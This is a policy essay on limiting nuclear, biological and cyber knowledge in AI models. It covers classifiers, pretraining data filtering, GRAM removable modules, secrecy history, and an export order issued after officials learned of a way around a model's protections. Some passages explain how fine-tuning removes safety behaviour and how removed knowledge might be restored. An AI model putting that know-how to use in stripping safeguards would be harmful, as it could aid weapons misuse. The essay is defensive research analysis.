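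A larger test also wouldn't fix the indicators' reliance on tests of Claude, which presumably never learned from classified documents. Those tests show what a model can do with public knowledge, and they may miss questions that would be dangerous to put to a model that knew more. The list also had to leave out whatever NNSA couldn't share, so the classifier can't detect a secret in an answer, and neither can any tester without a clearance. However, a company looking for misuse mainly needs to know what the user is trying to do, and the agency that checked the labels does know the secrets.

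### Why the filter stays on the server

The classifier is separate software on Anthropic's servers, so nothing like it comes with downloaded weights. Even if the developer of an open-weight model also publishes a classifier, nobody has to run it. A utility that hosts an open model for its staff controls the server and could run a classifier there, but it would need either the indicators to build one or a finished classifier. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, but this may not help a small reactor company or a university.

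A model's habit of refusing dangerous requests comes with its weights, but further fine-tuning can remove it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier work and found that several hundred steps or fewer could consistently undo protections added after a model's main training. Those protections mostly change how the model responds and leave the underlying knowledge in place. Some researchers therefore filter the training data to keep the knowledge out from the start.

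### Leaving material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, tried this with biology. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 papers on sensitive biology, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. In the stricter version, they dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4 percent of the main training collection. In the milder version, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents for the last stage of training and put back the ones it classed as harmless. The classifier added less than one percent to the computation needed for training.

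"Deep Ignorance" trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which text about sensitive biology had been filtered. The filtered models did much worse on questions about that biology, which serve as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and no worse on unrelated tests. They still lacked much of this knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times what earlier protections had withstood. But they could use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt.

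Filtering seems to work better on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which larger models lost more of their ability in the filtered subject. Small models learn little specialist knowledge even without filtering, so it affects them less.

Weapons knowledge may be hard to remove by filtering because it is a narrow part of nuclear science and is closely tied to the rest. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reaches a similar view and adds that filtering niche scientific topics has not produced lasting protection. It leaves open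 whether filtering can limit a dangerous ability that is closely tied to a useful one.

A strict keyword filter would remove most of what a reactor engineer needs, because words like "plutonium" and "enrichment" appear throughout ordinary fuel-cycle documents. A finer filter could remove single words or passages and keep the rest of the document, though someone would still have to decide which ones to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores this finer filtering, partly because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents.

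Experts with access to Restricted Data are best able to decide what to filter out, but the classification rule forbids them to confirm which public documents contain secrets. A published filter could reveal the same information. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code, and if a nuclear filter were released the same way, anyone could run it over a public archive and see which documents it picked out. NNSA might avoid this problem by approving a vaguer list of subjects, as it did for Anthropic's classifier, but a vaguer list would remove more harmless material.

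It is also unclear how much a weapons filter would achieve. Apart from leaks and mistakes, public documents shouldn't contain weapons secrets, so the filter would mostly remove history, policy and general descriptions, material that safeguards analysts need. A developer might still remove it to make it harder for a model to piece together secrets, but no experiment has shown that this would work.

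### Moonshot's cut

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of a far larger model, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has open weights and nearly three trillion parameters. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, it solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material and 33.3 percent for the previous model, Kimi K3.

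The released version failed twice as often as the unfiltered one, so the filter had an effect, but it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training in coding and hundreds of other areas. The filter therefore presumably applied only to that later training, after the model had already learned a good deal about attacks. Finding and exploiting software flaws also depends on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve.

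The comparison with nuclear knowledge is loose, because a model can practise an attack on a computer and see at once whether it worked, but it can't check a guess about a weapon that way. Still, Moonshot's figures show that a model can get much better at a subject even when its developer leaves out the material on it.

### Removable modules

Filtering also forces a developer to choose between a model with nuclear knowledge and one without it, or to pay to train both. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose training a single model with removable parts, using a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Most of the team works at AE Studio, and two members work at Anthropic.

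A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer contains a large block of neurons known as an MLP. GRAM keeps a large core block in every layer and adds a small module for each sensitive subject. The block's output is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where E₁ is the core block and the other E's are the modules. Each m is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on.

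The researchers label the training data by subject. When the model trains on a nuclear paper, the core and the nuclear module process it together. Training always adjusts the module, but it adjusts the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Training on ordinary text always adjusts the core. In a fifth of the batches of ordinary text, the software also turns on a module at random, so that the core learns to work both with and without the modules.

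Knowledge specific to nuclear papers therefore tends to collect in the nuclear module, and the developer can remove it by setting the module's m to 0. In an open release, the developer would have to delete the module, because a user could otherwise turn it back on.

### Measuring what a model has lost

To compare subjects, Roland and colleagues ask how much training an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well. They train a baseline model on all the data and record its loss, or prediction error, as training goes on. The curve they fit is

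L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants for that subject. Turning the curve around gives the number of steps at which the baseline reached a given loss ℓ:

s = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio is this number for the model under test divided by the same number for the finished baseline. A model with a ratio of 0.6 is as good at predicting nuclear papers as the baseline was after 60 percent of its training. Small differences in loss can change the ratio a lot. If α were 0.1 and s₀ negligible, a loss 5 percent above the baseline's would give a ratio of 0.61.

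A ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean the model has kept 60 percent of its nuclear knowledge, because much of any paper is ordinary English that a model can predict without knowing the subject. The team's first experiment shows this. It used two million computer-written children's stories and treated four topics, such as alien encounters, as the sensitive subjects.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them |
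|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, so a model with no knowledge of a topic should score roughly that on this test. GRAM's score was very close. Unlearning, which tries to erase a subject from a finished model, seemed less effective at first, and a little fine-tuning reversed almost all of its effect.

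Given the start of a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home, the full model wrote about a spaceship and an alien. With the alien module off, GRAM wrote about tiny robots working in the fields, without stopping or indicating that anything was missing. A nuclear model with a module off might likewise give an engineer a fluent answer drawn from related subjects.

### Results with nuclear papers

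The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The nuclear papers came from OSTI, the Department of Energy's public repository, and from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. Each module had 49 million parameters, about 6 percent of the number in the baseline model.

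GRAM predicted general text nearly as well as the baseline. On the special subjects, it kept and lost nearly the same knowledge as separately filtered models, although training five filtered models takes five times as much computation. With the virology module on, for example, GRAM's ratio for virology was about 0.98.

Roland and colleagues also fine-tuned every model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, or 1.3 percent of what the baseline had seen on that subject. GRAM regained about as little as the filtered models did, but the unlearned models regained most of what they had lost. The researchers describe this as a test against someone with limited means. They expect much more data or computation to bring back part of a subject even in a filtered model.

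The team repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects but stayed close to it on general text. Every run kept virology and removed nuclear physics, cybersecurity and Lisp. The results average the three removed subjects, so they don't show the effect on nuclear physics alone.

Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, partly because of how the test was designed. The team fine-tuned every size on the same half million tokens, while the baseline's training data grew with model size. At 5 billion parameters, those tokens were about 0.2 percent of the nuclear text the baseline had seen. The team trained the two largest sizes only once each. Even the largest model is hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the researchers don't know whether the trend continues or how well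 the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

The results with missing labels should interest laboratories with old archives. The team removed half of the subject labels and trained smaller models, with 400 million parameters. Filtering then treated every unlabelled nuclear paper as general text, and its ratio on the removed subjects rose to 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. The researchers suggest, but haven't directly tested, that once labelled papers have made a module the best place for nuclear knowledge, similar unlabelled papers add to it as well.

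### What the nuclear module takes with it

Roland and colleagues gave all nuclear papers the same label, so the module covers nuclear physics as a whole. They tested the model without the module on a sentence about how the energy of an atomic nucleus changes as it deforms and splits. The model had trouble predicting words such as "fission" and "scission", but handled the grammar as before. The sentence is about basic fission theory and describes neither a reactor nor a weapon. Removing the module therefore removes physics that both depend on, along with whatever the model had learned about reactors.

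A company could release an open model without the nuclear module, but reactor engineers would be among the users who lost the most. Turning the module down instead of off wouldn't help them. The team found that setting a module to any strength between 0 and 1 restored a matching share of the ability, but a half-strength nuclear module would presumably be weaker at both reactors and weapons.

The obvious refinement is to use separate modules for reactors and weapons. GRAM has kept as many as 20 story topics apart, but reactors and weapons share some physics. If that physics ends up in the core or the reactor module, it remains after the weapons module is removed, and a capable model can reason from it. If it ends up in the weapons module, the reactor engineers lose it when that module is removed. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible with any method when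 a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

The most sensible division would leave the shared physics in the core, because most of it is in textbooks and hiding it would protect little. The weapons module would then hold only weapons-specific knowledge. In a model trained on public documents, that would mostly be the same history and general description that a filter would remove.

GRAM, as used in the main experiment, also wouldn't keep controlled documents fully separate. Half of the nuclear batches adjusted the core as well as the module, so deleting the module wouldn't delete everything the model had learned from them. In the tests on children's stories, the ratio for removed topics was 0.69 when special topics never adjusted the core and 0.89 when they always did.

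A laboratory with export-controlled or classified documents would do better with the adapters that Roland and colleagues used for comparison. They trained a base model on general text only, which kept the special documents out of its training, then froze it and trained a separate adapter for each subject. At 800 million parameters, this worked about as well as GRAM. But adapters did worse than GRAM when the team switched on several at once, which matters to an engineer who needs more than one.

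### Teaching the model about reactors again

Suppose a developer filters nuclear material out of an open model's training data, and a utility then fine-tunes the model on reactor handbooks. The model would learn reactor facts and some of the physics that reactors and weapons share. The handbooks contain no weapon designs, and fine-tuning could not recover any from the model because it never learned them. In principle, then, the utility could add reactor knowledge and little else.

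If a model learned about weapons and then had that knowledge suppressed, a utility that fine-tunes it on the same handbooks might unintentionally weaken its protections. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research which found that fine-tuning on a related task can quickly revive abilities that only seemed to be gone. That risk is a good reason to prefer a filtered model to an unlearned one, but the research didn't involve reactors or weapons.

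Roland and colleagues don't answer this question either, because they fine-tuned their models on nuclear papers and tested them on other nuclear papers. To find out whether reactor training brings back weapons knowledge, someone would have to train on reactor texts alone and test the two subjects separately. Public questions could cover the general history and principles of weapons, but only cleared government testers could check for secret information.

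There is also little evidence on how well a model without weapons knowledge would handle reactor work. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma for the reactor operator exam, it had presumably already learned the underlying physics. A utility that started with a model lacking nuclear physics might need to train it on many textbooks and papers before the utility's own documents were of much use.

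Some protections would make removed knowledge even harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical texts from the training data of a model with one billion parameters and, during the same training, repeatedly adjusted the model to predict such texts less well. Bringing it up to the level of an unfiltered model then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. This is a strong result against misuse, but every user who wants the knowledge back would need the extra text. A nuclear version would also hinder the utility, unless the developer could limit it to weapons knowledge.

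Retrieval may be the easier route. The filtered biology models could use information in their prompts, so a filtered nuclear model should be able to answer many questions from a handbook that the utility supplies. It would probably do worse on problems that require intuition about the subject, such as judging whether a calculated result is plausible. It could also explain a sensitive document that someone put in the prompt, though that person would already have the document.

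Even a perfect separation would limit only what the model contains when it is downloaded. Roland and colleagues built their nuclear module from about 40 million tokens of publicly available papers, and someone with modest computing resources could train an adapter on the same material.

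## How much do nuclear secrets protect, and how much could a model add?

Keeping nuclear knowledge out of a model matters most if lack of knowledge is what stops people from building weapons. For most of them, the bigger obstacle is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a model can't supply either. But making those materials also takes knowledge, which states have found harder to acquire than a weapon design on paper. There is very little public evidence on how much AI helps people make the materials or design a weapon.

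### Material or knowledge

Theodore Taylor, who designed American nuclear weapons, argued in the 1970s that even terrorists could design a crude one and lacked only the plutonium or enriched uranium. He wanted governments to guard these materials better. Others concluded that secrecy was pointless. The Harvard Crimson's *ABCs of Bombs*, written during the *Progressive* case in 1979, said it was hopeless to try to suppress public knowledge of the bomb.

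In the late 1960s, James Frank, a weapons designer at Lawrence Livermore, thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts but that understanding was much harder to pass on. His view differed from a common postwar belief that a few sheets of paper could carry the secret of the bomb to another country. National Security Archive (2025), which published his remarks, connects them with what sociologists call tacit knowledge, the skill people gain from practice and from working beside experienced colleagues. The archive considers material the most significant barrier but still thinks it right to protect weapon designs.

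These positions are easier to reconcile if one asks what holds a particular programme up. Suppose a government needs M years to produce the material and D years to design a weapon, and works on both at once. Leaving aside the final construction, it needs

T = max(M, D)

If M is ten years and D is three, a model that made the design instantly available would save no time, while one that shortened material production by a fifth would save two years. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever producing the material takes longer than designing the weapon. If a group steals finished material, M is close to zero and most of the remaining work is design, so design secrets protect most when security for the material has already failed.

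### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only open literature. It wanted to know what the next country to seek a bomb, the "Nth country", could do without access to secrets. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. After about three person-years of work they had a design, which the laboratory put through a hypothetical test in April 1967. They were later told that a bomb built to their design would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

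The experiment is good evidence that capable people can produce a credible design without access to secrets, but weaker evidence that others could. Frank doubted that any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of American PhDs in their subject. They could also use Livermore's computers and, unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, knew from the start that a bomb was possible. They saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it.

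Nobody built anything in the exercise, which assumed that the imaginary country had the workshops and plants it needed. Plutonium production was the major expense in its cost estimate. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* concludes that the limiting factor was material, not know-how. That is probably right for a country with good physicists, but the experiment didn't test how hard the material would be to get, so it can't prove the point. The article also points out that only five more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since, but treaties and alliances may explain that just as well as a shortage of plutonium.

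The supervising committee and the physicists could communicate only in writing, so that no facial expression would reveal whether an idea was right. An expert's reaction can save months of work on a bad idea. This precaution is somewhat relevant to AI because a model trained on public text can suggest many ideas but has no secret knowledge to check them against.

### Was the Princeton student's paper classified?

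In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate who described himself as below average, set out to prove Taylor right. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised the project on the condition that Dyson would provide no classified information. Phillips worked from declassified books and reports and his own calculations. He also got information by telephoning companies under false pretences, so the usual claim that he used only public sources is not quite accurate.

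Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified the paper. Time also reported that it "had to be classified" and that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap its author, Phillips. Neither account names an official or an order. Historical research suggests that Dyson took the paper out of circulation himself and that no agency seized it. Someone from the Pakistani embassy did try to buy the design, and Phillips went to the FBI. He then talked about the project on television and published a book about it.

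The less dramatic account is more convincing, and probably nobody formally classified the paper. It could still have been Restricted Data under the born-secret doctrine. The Harvard Crimson reported that the government had classified three undergraduates' designs, but it may also have been repeating an appealing story that wasn't true.

The paper is weaker evidence about weapons than the Nth Country Experiment, because Dyson thought its sketch of the bomb was too rough for anyone to say whether it would explode. But he was frightened by how quickly and easily a twenty-year-old had collected the information. Collecting information is also the part of the work that a language model with a search tool does best.

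### What the Khan network sold

The centrifuge designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan took from the Netherlands in the 1970s saved Pakistan much development work. Within about ten years of his return, the country could produce highly enriched uranium. From the late 1980s, Khan and a network of foreign businesspeople sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The trade continued until American and British intelligence exposed it in 2003.

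The customers had different results. Libya bought drawings, parts and documents on weapon design, but it had few engineers with the right experience and gave up its programme in December 2003 without a working enrichment plant. Iran bought its first drawings and parts in 1987 and did not announce that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade until 2006. Inexperience probably explains some of that delay, though politics and trouble with suppliers also contributed.

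Khan's career is the best evidence that secrets about making fissile material are worth keeping, but it also shows how little one country's secrecy can achieve. The Atomic Energy Commission began restricting private centrifuge work in the United States around 1960 because it feared small plants that a government could easily hide, but Khan got his designs from a European programme. His network sold hardware and contacts as well as information, and a model could replace only the information.

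### What secrecy has cost

Secrecy has sometimes worked as intended. In 1940 American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would suit a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thinks the German effort might have gone quite differently if its scientists had read the American paper. But the lack of publications was also a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that well-known American names had disappeared from the journals, concluded that the United States was working on fission in secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

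After the war, the main complaint about secrecy came from people who wanted to use the science. V. Lawrence Parsegian, an engineering professor, told Congress in 1957 that only a favoured few could see current reactor technology, so only they could be expected to improve it. The government declassified much of that technology in the following years, but laser fusion, which produces energy by compressing small fuel pellets with lasers, stayed secret for much longer.

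Livermore had worked on laser fusion in secret since 1960. Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had once worked at Los Alamos, developed his own version in the late 1960s and found a private backer, Keeve Siegel. Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015) recounts that when Brueckner told the government about it in October 1969, officials ordered the two men to stop at once. They thought his idea came too close to the hydrogen bomb, and later threatened him with prison. Siegel complained to the newspapers. In 1972 the government let a Livermore physicist, John Nuckolls, outline the method at a conference and in *Nature*. The disclosure ended part of the secrecy, but it also erased most of the lead Siegel's company had over competitors.

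Many details of laser fusion research remained classified until December 1993. By then, according to *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (Physics Today, 1994), scientists in other countries were publishing results, many of which duplicated earlier classified American work. They had worked out the physics despite the restrictions, which had kept American scientists from publishing first.

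Secrecy can fairly be blamed for interrupting a private project and for two decades in which scientists repeated one another's work, but not for the lack of laser fusion power plants. The lasers of the 1970s were too weak, and Inverse reports that Siegel's company achieved far less than Brueckner had promised.

Alex Wellerstein, a historian at the Stevens Institute of Technology who pieced this story together from declassified files, sees it as a sign that the early Cold War secrecy system, which officials had designed for a few governments and laboratories, worked less and less well as more people around the world entered the field. He also writes, in a passage quoted by Secrecy News (2021), that "disclosure could be a form of control as well", because releasing some information helps officials justify withholding the rest. The 1972 release of an outline of laser fusion fits that description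 quite well.

Scientists argued against secrecy from the beginning. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a manuscript that nine young physicists wrote soon after the Second World War to show how futile scientific secrecy was. The manuscript quickly became a test of how much they were free to say.

### What AI developers publish about nuclear risk

AI companies often group nuclear weapons with chemical, biological and radiological ones under the abbreviation CBRN, but their 2025 safety frameworks gave different weight to nuclear risk. Anthropic and Google DeepMind set thresholds for all four kinds of weapon as a group. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 listed nuclear and radiological risk as a separate category, but only among subjects for further research. It formally tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Meta's framework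 of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but set no nuclear threshold.

The companies have published few results. OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 on nuclear questions before releasing it in February 2025, but acknowledged that it could draw no firm conclusions because it had used only unclassified information. Anthropic has access to better tests because NNSA examines its models, but it said when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 that it does not publish the results. NNSA gives Anthropic itself only general findings and guidance.

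Detailed scores could reveal secrets by confirming which answers were right, but withholding them leaves outsiders with little to judge by. No independent group appears to have published a measurement of how much a model helps someone with nuclear weapons work. The Los Alamos benchmark described earlier tests textbook knowledge instead. Even a reassuring result from NNSA would need careful interpretation, since a model may do badly only because it never saw sensitive material. Heidy Khlaaf has raised this objection about Anthropic's classifier.

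NNSA could say a little more about its tests by publishing whether a model made a clear difference, without revealing the questions. The Nth Country Experiment offers a precedent. Livermore treated two facts about it as unclassified: the physicists had used only open sources, and they had succeeded. Everything else was secret, and the Department of Energy still withholds the list of public documents they read.

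### What a model could speed up

Current models can read technical literature quickly, do advanced physics and write simulation code. They could probably shorten the kind of work that took Livermore's physicists three person-years. This would matter little to a government, because one that can pay for an enrichment plant can also hire physicists. Groups with no physicists would gain the most, but they are also the least likely to obtain fissile material. Selden believed that a terrorist group could build a weapon, but only if the group had real technical skill and a lot of resources.

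Zhang and Henderson's suggestion that governments concentrate on later steps towards a weapon is most persuasive here. If models make design knowledge easier to find, guarding nuclear material matters more, because it may be the only barrier left.

Practical experience is harder to assess. An engineer whose equipment keeps failing could describe the fault to a model, add photographs and measurements, and ask what to try next. This is more like consulting an experienced colleague than reading a manual. The advice would still depend on what the model had learned, and public papers usually describe what worked in much more detail than what went wrong. A model also can't give anyone manual skill or detect a flaw that nobody thought to measure.

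### What this means for fine-tuning

Restricting a model trained to prepare reactor operators or draft licence applications would do little to keep anyone from building nuclear weapons, because the general physics it teaches is already in libraries. Reactors produce plutonium, so advice on running one isn't entirely harmless. But to make a weapon with that advice, a government would need a reactor and a reprocessing plant, which are much easier for inspectors to find than a model file. A broad restriction would also repeat the mistake made with laser fusion and cut off many legitimate users.

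The case for restricting models trained on unpublished enrichment or reprocessing technology is stronger, because these models could help a state produce the material itself, reducing M in the formula above. The history of the Khan network suggests that drawings help an inexperienced state but may not be enough on their own. An enrichment company's records of failed parts, repairs and adjustments could help further, because they contain some of what engineers otherwise learn on the job.

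A company would also want to fine-tune on such records, because its own engineers would find them useful every day. Reviewers who looked only for design drawings and classified numbers could miss them. Before sharing an adapter outside the company, its makers should ask whether it can diagnose problems that would otherwise require an experienced enrichment engineer.

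## Do biology and cybersecurity have anything comparable?

Neither biology nor cybersecurity has a true counterpart to Restricted Data, because no American law makes biological or software knowledge secret from the moment someone produces it. The government still has some control over dangerous knowledge in both fields, including through export rules that cover some unpublished know-how. But it mostly regulates pathogens and research funding in biology, and mostly punishes what people do to computers in cybersecurity. Code-breaking comes closest to nuclear secrecy, and the government spent the autumn of 2026 trying to slow research on it at private AI companies.

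| What the law attaches to | Nuclear | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Restricted Data, whoever creates it | Only information that the government owns, controls or has someone produce | The same, plus a criminal law on secrets about codes |
| Material | Special nuclear material | Listed pathogens and toxins | Almost nothing |
| Conduct | Communicating Restricted Data with reason to expect harm | Making a biological weapon, or teaching others to with criminal intent | Breaking into computers or damaging them |
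| Funding | Grantees may lose the protections for private information | Rules on dangerous experiments | No special rules |
| Export | Part 810 and NRC licences | Pathogens, some equipment and unpublished technology | Tools for breaking into computers or defeating encryption |

### Pathogens, papers and grants

Federal law controls dangerous organisms much more strictly than writing about them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture keep a list of several dozen pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, including the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. A laboratory must register before it may possess, use or transfer one, and the FBI checks the staff with access. Unregistered possession can bring five years in prison. The rules extend to genetic material that can produce an infectious virus by itself, but not to a written record of its sequence.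 They therefore don't cover a language model, even one trained on every published paper about anthrax.

Some laws do restrict information. Since 1999 it has been a crime to distribute instructions for a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them in a violent federal crime, or to give them to someone known to be planning such a use. The maximum sentence is 20 years. This offence is much narrower than the Atomic Energy Act's, which requires only reason to believe that someone will use the data to cause harm or help a foreign nation. A Congressional Research Service report also lists a 2002 bioterrorism law among those that permit restrictions on scientific information. But that law mainly protects records of which laboratories hold which pathogens, so it is closer to the rules on Safeguards Information than to those on Restricted Data.

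Classification and export control largely do not cover scientific papers. Congressional Research Service (2006) noted that recent publications that had raised security concerns fell outside the areas these controls traditionally cover. The government had set up an advisory board on biosecurity to judge whether proposed federally funded research was a threat. In 2011, two teams with federal grants altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The board advised the journals to leave out the details but could not compel them to. It changed its advice in March 2012, after the scientists had revised their papers, and both papers appeared that year.

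One of the two teams worked in Rotterdam, and the Dutch government went further by requiring the team's leader, Ron Fouchier, to get an export licence before he sent his manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. The case shows that a government can apply export law to a biology paper. Doing so would be harder in the United States, because the Commerce Department's export rules exempt manuscripts submitted for publication.

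The Commerce Department controls the export of many pathogens and of unpublished technology for producing them. In January 2025 it added controls on some laboratory instruments, partly because they produce data well suited to training AI models. The new controls cover the instruments and the technology for making them, but not the resulting data.

The government has more influence over the research it pays for. A directive that President Reagan signed in 1985, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007), covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, these results should stay open as far as possible, and the government should classify any that national security requires it to control. The directive provides no category for results too risky to publish freely but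 not sensitive enough to classify.

In biology, the rules on dangerous experiments are conditions of federal funding. A White House policy written in 2024 would have required funded institutions to review work that could make a pathogen more dangerous, but only encouraged them to oversee computer models. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for such experiments and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. Institutions that break the new rules may lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, including new legislation if officials found that they lacked the power to control it. This suggests that the government had nothing like the Restricted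 Data provisions for biology.

### Restricting what biological models learn

Some biologists want to fill part of this gap by controlling access to data. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, report that more than 100 researchers endorsed the idea after a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where geneticists agreed on limits for their own experiments. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. A dataset's level depends on what it could enable an AI model to do, and higher levels have stricter conditions for access. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the proposal to how hospitals handle sensitive health records. Most biological data would remain open,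 and only the narrow part that materially increases the potential for misuse would need protection.

This system is much milder than nuclear secrecy. It restricts access to collections of data, not knowledge of a subject, so a scientist who reached the same result independently would not automatically hold a secret. Filtering dangerous material out of an open-weight model's training data doesn't stop users from finding that material and training the model on it later. Controlled access would make the material harder to find, unless someone has already published it.

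Critics doubt that filtering training data can remove a model's dangerous abilities without also removing useful ones. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that nobody can identify in advance which data to remove so that a model can't predict, for example, greater virulence in a virus but can still predict that a virus used in a vaccine is harmless. The main option would be to leave out large amounts of data. The stricter biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues used gives this view some support, because it also removed harmless documents. But they filtered text for a language model, while the National Academies were concerned mainly with models trained on biological measurements and sequences.

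Another objection concerns speed. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked at the start of that outbreak. Chinese scientists posted the virus's genome in January 2020, and vaccine developers abroad began work within days. Requiring each developer to apply for access could have delayed that early work. An emergency exemption might avoid the delay, but someone would have to grant it before knowing how dangerous the pathogen was.

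A related proposal, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), covers the finished tools. It would sort biological AI models by risk and have providers verify who their users are and whether they have a legitimate purpose. The monitoring NTI wants is practical when a model runs on the provider's own server, but after an open-weight model is released, the provider can't check who is using it or for what.

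### Attacks on computers

American computer-crime law punishes people for entering computers without permission or damaging them. A researcher who publishes a software flaw, or even a program that exploits it, usually commits no offence. But someone who helps a particular attacker may be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime. Under this approach, it would be lawful to train an adapter on reports of software flaws, and its maker would risk prosecution mainly for taking part in an attack.

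Under rules that took effect in 2022, the Commerce Department also controls software that generates, commands or delivers intrusion programs, and technology for developing those programs. When Commerce proposed an earlier version in 2015, security researchers protested that it would prevent them from warning one another about flaws. The final rules exempt technology that people share to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and they don't cover published technology. The rules reflect an important difference from nuclear law. No one can change the physics of fission, but a software company can fix a flaw once it knows about it, so spreading the information can make people safer.

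AI developers have added their own restrictions. According to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Amazon, Apple, Google and other companies limited access to a model so they could fix serious flaws before attackers found them. OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests than its ordinary models, only to vetted participants in the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. By June 2026 Anthropic had opened its Mythos model to more than 150 organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. These programmes are a little like security clearances, but a company decides who qualifies and can change that decision.

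### An export order against a hosted model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department took a much more forceful step, ordering Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials seemed to have learned of a way around Fable's protections. Anthropic thought this method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the risk was far more serious. Rozenshtein (2026) describes both positions in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

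The order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the method as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

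The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users in certain countries, but applied to all foreigners. Letting someone use a hosted model also may not count as releasing technology, because the user sees only the model's answers, not its weights. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. But the department's rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, so the possibility of copying a model from its answers probably doesn't make access to it a controlled release.

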